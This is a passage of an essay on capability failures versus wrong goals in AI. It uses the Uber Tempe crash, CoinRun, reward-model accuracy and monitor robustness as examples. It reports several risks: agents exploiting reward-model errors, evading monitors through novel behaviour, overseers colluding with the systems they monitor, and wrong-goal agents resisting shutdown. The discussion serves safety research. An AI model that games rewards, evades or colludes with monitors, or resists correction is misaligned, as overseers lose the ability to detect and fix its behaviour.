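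The car had enough time to stop. It was traveling at about 44 mph when it detected her, roughly 100 meters before impact. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so it could have stopped in about 40 meters. But it determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds beforehand, too late to avoid it within those limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, and relied on the operator, who was looking down until about a second before the crash, to take over. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

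According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her, not the perception failure. Uber's poor safety procedures contributed. The report also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks from the system's limitations, including its inability to classify the woman correctly and predict her path. For a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, NTSB did include the system in the probable cause. Tesla's Autopilot had steered a car into the area between diverging lanes "due to system limitations", and the distracted driver had not responded.

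Nothing in the Tempe findings suggests that the car was pursuing the wrong goal. The failure came partly from rules that engineers had chosen, such as ignoring an object's earlier positions whenever the system reclassified it, so it isn't a pure case of distribution shift either. Still, testers could have revealed it with a capability test, by staging many crossings away from crosswalks, some by people pushing bicycles, and measuring how often the system predicted their paths in time to stop. An average over ordinary traffic might have hidden the problem, because such crossings are rare.

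The 2021 claim is more convincing about how hard a failure is to correct than about how much damage an accident does. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The faulty system did nothing to prevent these repairs, but a capable agent with a wrong goal might, because it could hinder people who try to shut it down, as Mikulik pointed out. The damage from a capability failure therefore depends on how quickly people can notice and fix it, and they were too slow in Tempe and in the Flash Crash.

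Another argument for prioritizing wrong goals is that capability failures may become rarer as systems improve, while wrong goals become more dangerous. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that ordinary progress would eliminate capability failures, noting that models trained on petabytes of driving data still failed in rare road situations. For example, a car should ignore a stop sign that is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Their evidence dates from 2021 and newer systems may do better, but researchers can find out only by continuing to measure competence in unusual conditions.

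### Models that train and monitor other models

Competence under shift also matters when one model helps to train another. A reward model predicts which answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train a language model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x:

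p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

Here r is the reward model's score, and scores of 2 and 1 give a predicted probability of about 0.73. In the paper's setup, a weaker model scores pairs of answers, and a stronger model learns to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. If the weaker model misjudges an unfamiliar answer, the stronger model learns from the mistake as though it were correct.

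Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a system trained to maximize a learned reward has an incentive to find and exploit the reward model's errors, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. They therefore recommend regularly testing reward models for loopholes. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* similarly argues that training partly rewards systems for exploiting mistakes in the models that give them feedback.

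In a later essay on open problems in AI safety, Hendrycks and Woodside extend the argument to monitors, which watch other systems for destructive behavior. If a monitor works only on familiar misbehavior, an agent can avoid detection by doing something new. The same weakness could affect tests for wrong goals, some of which use language models as judges. One model rated the answers in the experiments on emergent misalignment, and another checked ScopeBench's unsuccessful runs for violations. If such judges become less accurate on unfamiliar answers, so do the scores for conduct.

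#### Accuracy on unfamiliar preferences

Researchers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of answers it did not see in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. A model that ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly and ties on 4 has an accuracy of 92%.

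High test accuracy can be misleading because training a language model changes the answers that the reward model has to score. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 90 of 100 test pairs. A reward model that scored answers only by length would be 90% accurate. A language model trained on those scores would learn to pad its answers, and the reward model would then score padded answers above better, shorter ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the trained language model's answers the "reward-model generalization gap."

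Recent results suggest that reward models often struggle with unfamiliar preferences. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 examples covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The prompts were designed to express different preferences, and each had two paraphrases. The best model picked the right answer from a set of candidates only 49.27% of the time. This is better than chance, because there were more than two candidates, but it is still a poor result for a model meant to guide training.

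Other work finds the same weakness when one model supervises another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that strong models trained on weaker models' preference labels could do well on familiar data but fail on other preference data sets. Limiting how far training changed the strong model's internal representations improved transfer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that combining several reward models improves robustness but does not remove all the blind spots that a language model could exploit.

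These scores are ambiguous in the same way as an agent's return. A reward model might fail RMGAP because it can't identify which answer fits the prompt, or because it reliably picks the kind of answer that most people like, even when a different one fits the prompt. Testers could distinguish the two failures by also counting how often the model picks the generally popular answer. The second failure would resemble goal misgeneralization in the reward model.

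#### What accuracy leaves out

High average accuracy also does little to protect a reward model against a system that searches for its mistakes. Suppose a reward model judges well but gives a far too high score to one bad answer in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 answers would miss this flaw about 90% of the time. A training process that tried 100,000 answers and favored the highest-scoring ones would almost certainly find it. A benchmark for reward models therefore needs to include a search for high-scoring bad answers as well as a random sample.

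Even a perfect reward model would not prevent goal misgeneralization. The reward in CoinRun was always correct, and agents still learned to run to the right. A better reward model would help only if developers used it in conditions where the intended goal and the proxy conflict.

Hendrycks and Woodside list another objection, which they do not necessarily endorse. If the overseer and the system it monitors are intelligent and can reason about each other, they might collude, which would make the overseer's robustness irrelevant. An overseer that chose to ignore misbehavior would have a problem with its goal, so a higher score on a competence test would not be reassuring.

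### Recognizing a wrong goal

Testers can see that a system has a wrong goal only if it is competent enough to pursue that goal, so any test for wrong goals has to include a competence score. Testers should also take that score into account when comparing two agents. In the invented example below, both agents play 100 levels in which the coin has been moved.

| Agent | Dies or gets stuck | Reaches the end without the coin | Gets the coin | Share of survived levels in which it misses the coin |
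|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Agents C and D each miss the coin in half of the levels they survive. Agent C might appear to have learned a better goal because it reaches the end without the coin half as often as Agent D, but it also survives half as many levels. The last column gives the rate among survived levels, m/(1 − d), where d and m are the shares of levels in the first two columns of figures. This rate is a fairer comparison than m, but it is still imperfect because the levels that Agent C survives may be unusually easy.

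If Agent C became better at surviving but kept the same goal, its results could match Agent D's. At 10 points a coin, its average return would rise from 2.5 to 5.0, but it would also run past the coin in twice as many levels. A benchmark that reported only the return would record this as an improvement.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues, who defended robustness research, recommended that researchers also study "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant can book flights with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. They warned that rare events could cause systems to pursue incorrect goals even if people had created aligned objectives. In their view, robustness research includes part of the problem that the 2021 critics thought the field had neglected.

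### When more competence makes things worse

Mikulik remarks that people might prefer a totally confused system to a capable one with the wrong objective, which challenges the whole case for capability robustness. Incompetence limits what a system with the wrong goal can achieve, and making the system more robust removes that limit. For example, Ngo and colleagues' planning agent in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* judges outcomes by a biased standard, so improving its capability robustness alone could make the outcome worse.

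A simple model shows when this is likely. Let c be the probability that a system stays competent under the shift, and g the probability that it has the intended goal. Let B be the benefit if it competently pursues the intended goal, H the harm if it competently pursues a wrong one, and A the harm if it becomes incompetent. Then

expected value = c × [gB − (1 − g)H] − (1 − c)A

More competence raises the expected value only if

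g > (H − A) / (B + H).

Suppose the benefit of competently pursuing the intended goal (B) is 1 and the harm of competently pursuing a wrong goal (H) is 9. If incompetence does no harm, greater competence helps only if the system is more than 90% likely to have the intended goal. If incompetence causes a harm of 4, the threshold falls to 50%. If incompetence causes more harm than competently pursuing a wrong goal, greater competence always helps.

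The Uber car probably belongs in the last category. Its incompetence killed someone, whereas a car that drove safely to the wrong address would cause much less harm. A powerful software agent might be at the other extreme. If confused, it might stop or produce useless output, but if it competently pursued the wrong goal, it could do serious damage and resist correction. Mikulik's preference makes sense for such an agent unless its developers have strong evidence about its goal, which capability benchmarks alone do not provide.

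The model assumes that competence and goals are independent, which is questionable because Shah doubts whether they can be clearly separated. A single change to training can also improve both. Practice with coins in varied places could teach an agent new jumps as well as the intended goal. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced wrong-goal failures.

It also matters which system becomes more competent. A better monitor makes it harder for an agent to misbehave unnoticed, without giving the agent new skills. Hendrycks and Woodside report that nearly all methods for defending image models against adversarial examples do not improve general capabilities, and that adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Developers could therefore strengthen some monitors without making the monitored systems more capable. The same may not hold for language,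 since they also report that training on adversarial examples written by people seems to improve text models' general capabilities.

A confused system can still be dangerous. The Uber system repeatedly changed its classification of the woman, but the car kept moving toward her. It would be safer for a system to recognize that a situation is unfamiliar and respond cautiously, such as by slowing down or asking a person for help. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend research on anomaly detection partly for this reason. Anomaly detection must also work under distribution shift, so developers would need to test a detector in conditions it has not encountered. The detector would also need to work early because, according to one objection in the essay, detecting a rogue system is of little use once nobody can stop it.
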